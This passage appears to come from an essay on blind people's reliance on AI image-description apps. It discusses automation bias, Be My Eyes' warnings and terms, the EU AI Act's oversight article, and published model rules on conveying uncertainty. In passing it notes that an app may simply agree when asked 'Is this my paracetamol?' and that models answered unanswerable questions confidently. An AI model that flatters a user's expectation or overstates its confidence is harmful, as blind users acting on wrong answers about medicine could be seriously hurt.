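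Participants without an AI found the right ingredient about half the time because they could see the meal. A blind person who had to name the contents of a tin before hearing a description would often be guessing, and she would learn nothing by waiting 30 seconds.

But she often has some expectation from the weight of the box or the shelf it was on. If she settles on it before the app speaks, she may be less likely to explain away a mismatch, as some participants did when they found reasons for the skateboarder in Clinton's tweet. She should keep the expectation to herself, because an app asked "Is this my paracetamol?" may simply agree. Buçinca and colleagues tested only people who could see the picture, so this adaptation would need its own trial with blind users.

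### What a provider tells blind users

In the September 2026 copy of its *Terms of Service*, Be My Eyes tells users not to use the service to cross a street, because there are too many variables for either volunteers or AI. It adds that the service is not a mobility aid and does not replace a white cane, a human guide or a guide dog. On its help page *Using Be My AI*, the company asks users not to give the app sensitive personal or financial information, and suggests asking a trusted friend or relative for help instead. OpenAI reported in 2023 that Be My Eyes was warning people not to rely on the app to read prescriptions or to check ingredient lists for allergens.

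A specific prohibition is easier to follow than a general warning. A blind user can follow "do not use this to cross the street" as long as she knows she is at a kerb, but to act on "AI can make mistakes" she has to work out which answer is wrong. The prohibition also makes sense under the earlier threshold, since a wrong answer could kill her and she has better tools for crossing, including her hearing and her cane.

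Medicines are harder because the alternatives vary. If the pharmacy is open, she can easily phone it, and the warning is good advice. If it's midnight and missing a dose would do serious harm, the earlier calculation put the threshold at 0.36, and following the app could be the better choice. Be My Eyes can't know which situation she is in. Its advice on financial papers has a similar weakness, because some of the people Dey and colleagues interviewed used AI to avoid showing private papers to people they knew.

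There is little evidence that warnings change what blind users do. Some participants in the diary study still asked about medicines after the researchers had cautioned them, and MacLeod and colleagues' participants still explained away wrong captions. But neither study had an unwarned group, so the warnings may have prevented some errors.

The American Foundation for the Blind wants platforms to label descriptions that AI wrote and to let users report errors. A label is more informative than a general caution because it lets readers trust AI captions and human-written ones to different degrees. Error reports would help less if they came only from blind users, who can report only the errors they discover.

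### Who carries the risk

A provider that tells people not to rely on its product makes the user bear the loss from a wrong answer. The Be My Eyes terms also require binding arbitration and waive class actions and jury trials, though users can opt out. A user who hasn't opted out would take a dispute to a private arbitrator individually, if the courts where she lives uphold such terms.

The objection to this arrangement is that the user can do least about the errors. The provider can test its app on thousands of blurred labels and improve it, while the user may never learn that the app read her the wrong dose. If the provider bears little of the loss, it also has less reason to spend money reducing errors.

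Providers can reasonably reply that an honest warning is better than silence, and that a company required to pay for every misread label might stop its app from reading medicine labels at all. A blind woman trying to read a label at midnight would then get no help from the app. Something similar happened when companies removed descriptions of faces that many blind users wanted.

Providers could keep the feature and publish how often the app misreads a dose, with separate rates for clear and poor photos. A user who knew that the app misread one dose in 20 could compare it with her other options and apply the threshold, which she cannot do with only the warning "Do not rely on this for prescriptions." She would still need to know whether her photo was clear.

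### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The people assigned to do so must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (paragraph 4(b)) and to disregard or reverse the output (paragraph 4(d)).

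An app that describes photographs almost certainly falls outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk AI. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. It also lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, but telling a user what is in a tin is not among them.

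Two kinds of app might be exceptions. The list includes systems intended to use biometric data to recognise emotions or sort people by sensitive characteristics, so an app whose maker offered it for reading moods from faces might qualify. EU law on medical devices also covers products meant to compensate for a disability, so an app whose maker sold it as such a device could fall within Article 14, but only if the device needed an outside assessment.

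Article 14 of the EU AI Act is written for overseers like radiologists or loan officers, who have other evidence and the authority to overrule the machine. A blind user at home would not be one of these overseers. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI also do not apply to someone using a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, had entered into force. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, instead of August 2026, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, instead of August 2027.

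Awareness helps only modestly, even for the people Article 14 covers. Skitka made her students aware of automation bias, much as paragraph 4(b) envisages, and this reduced only their commission errors.

### Developers' rules on uncertainty

Some AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked possible replies from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
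2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

If a wrong answer could cause serious harm, the model was supposed to add direct caveats and adjust its answer to avoid that harm. In its January 2026 constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Neither passage mentions users who cannot see the image.

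OpenAI's ranking suits users who can follow up a hedged answer. Suppose a model's hedged answers about medicines are right 70% of the time. A sighted person can look at the box again. The blind woman needs an answer to be at least 91% likely to be right before she acts on it, so she leaves the tablets alone. A hedged right answer therefore helps her no more than no answer, and a hedged wrong answer does her no harm. For soup her threshold is 60%, so she acts on hedged answers with the same 70% accuracy, and the ranking holds.

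Both documents set a standard that a model can meet only if it can detect when its answers are uncertain, but in the tests with altered science questions, models from 2025 answered most of the unanswerable ones. The rule about serious harm also requires information about the stakes, which users may not give. A woman may ask "What does this box say?" without mentioning that she is about to take a tablet. An app made for blind people could ask her whether she is about to take medicine before it guesses at a hidden digit.
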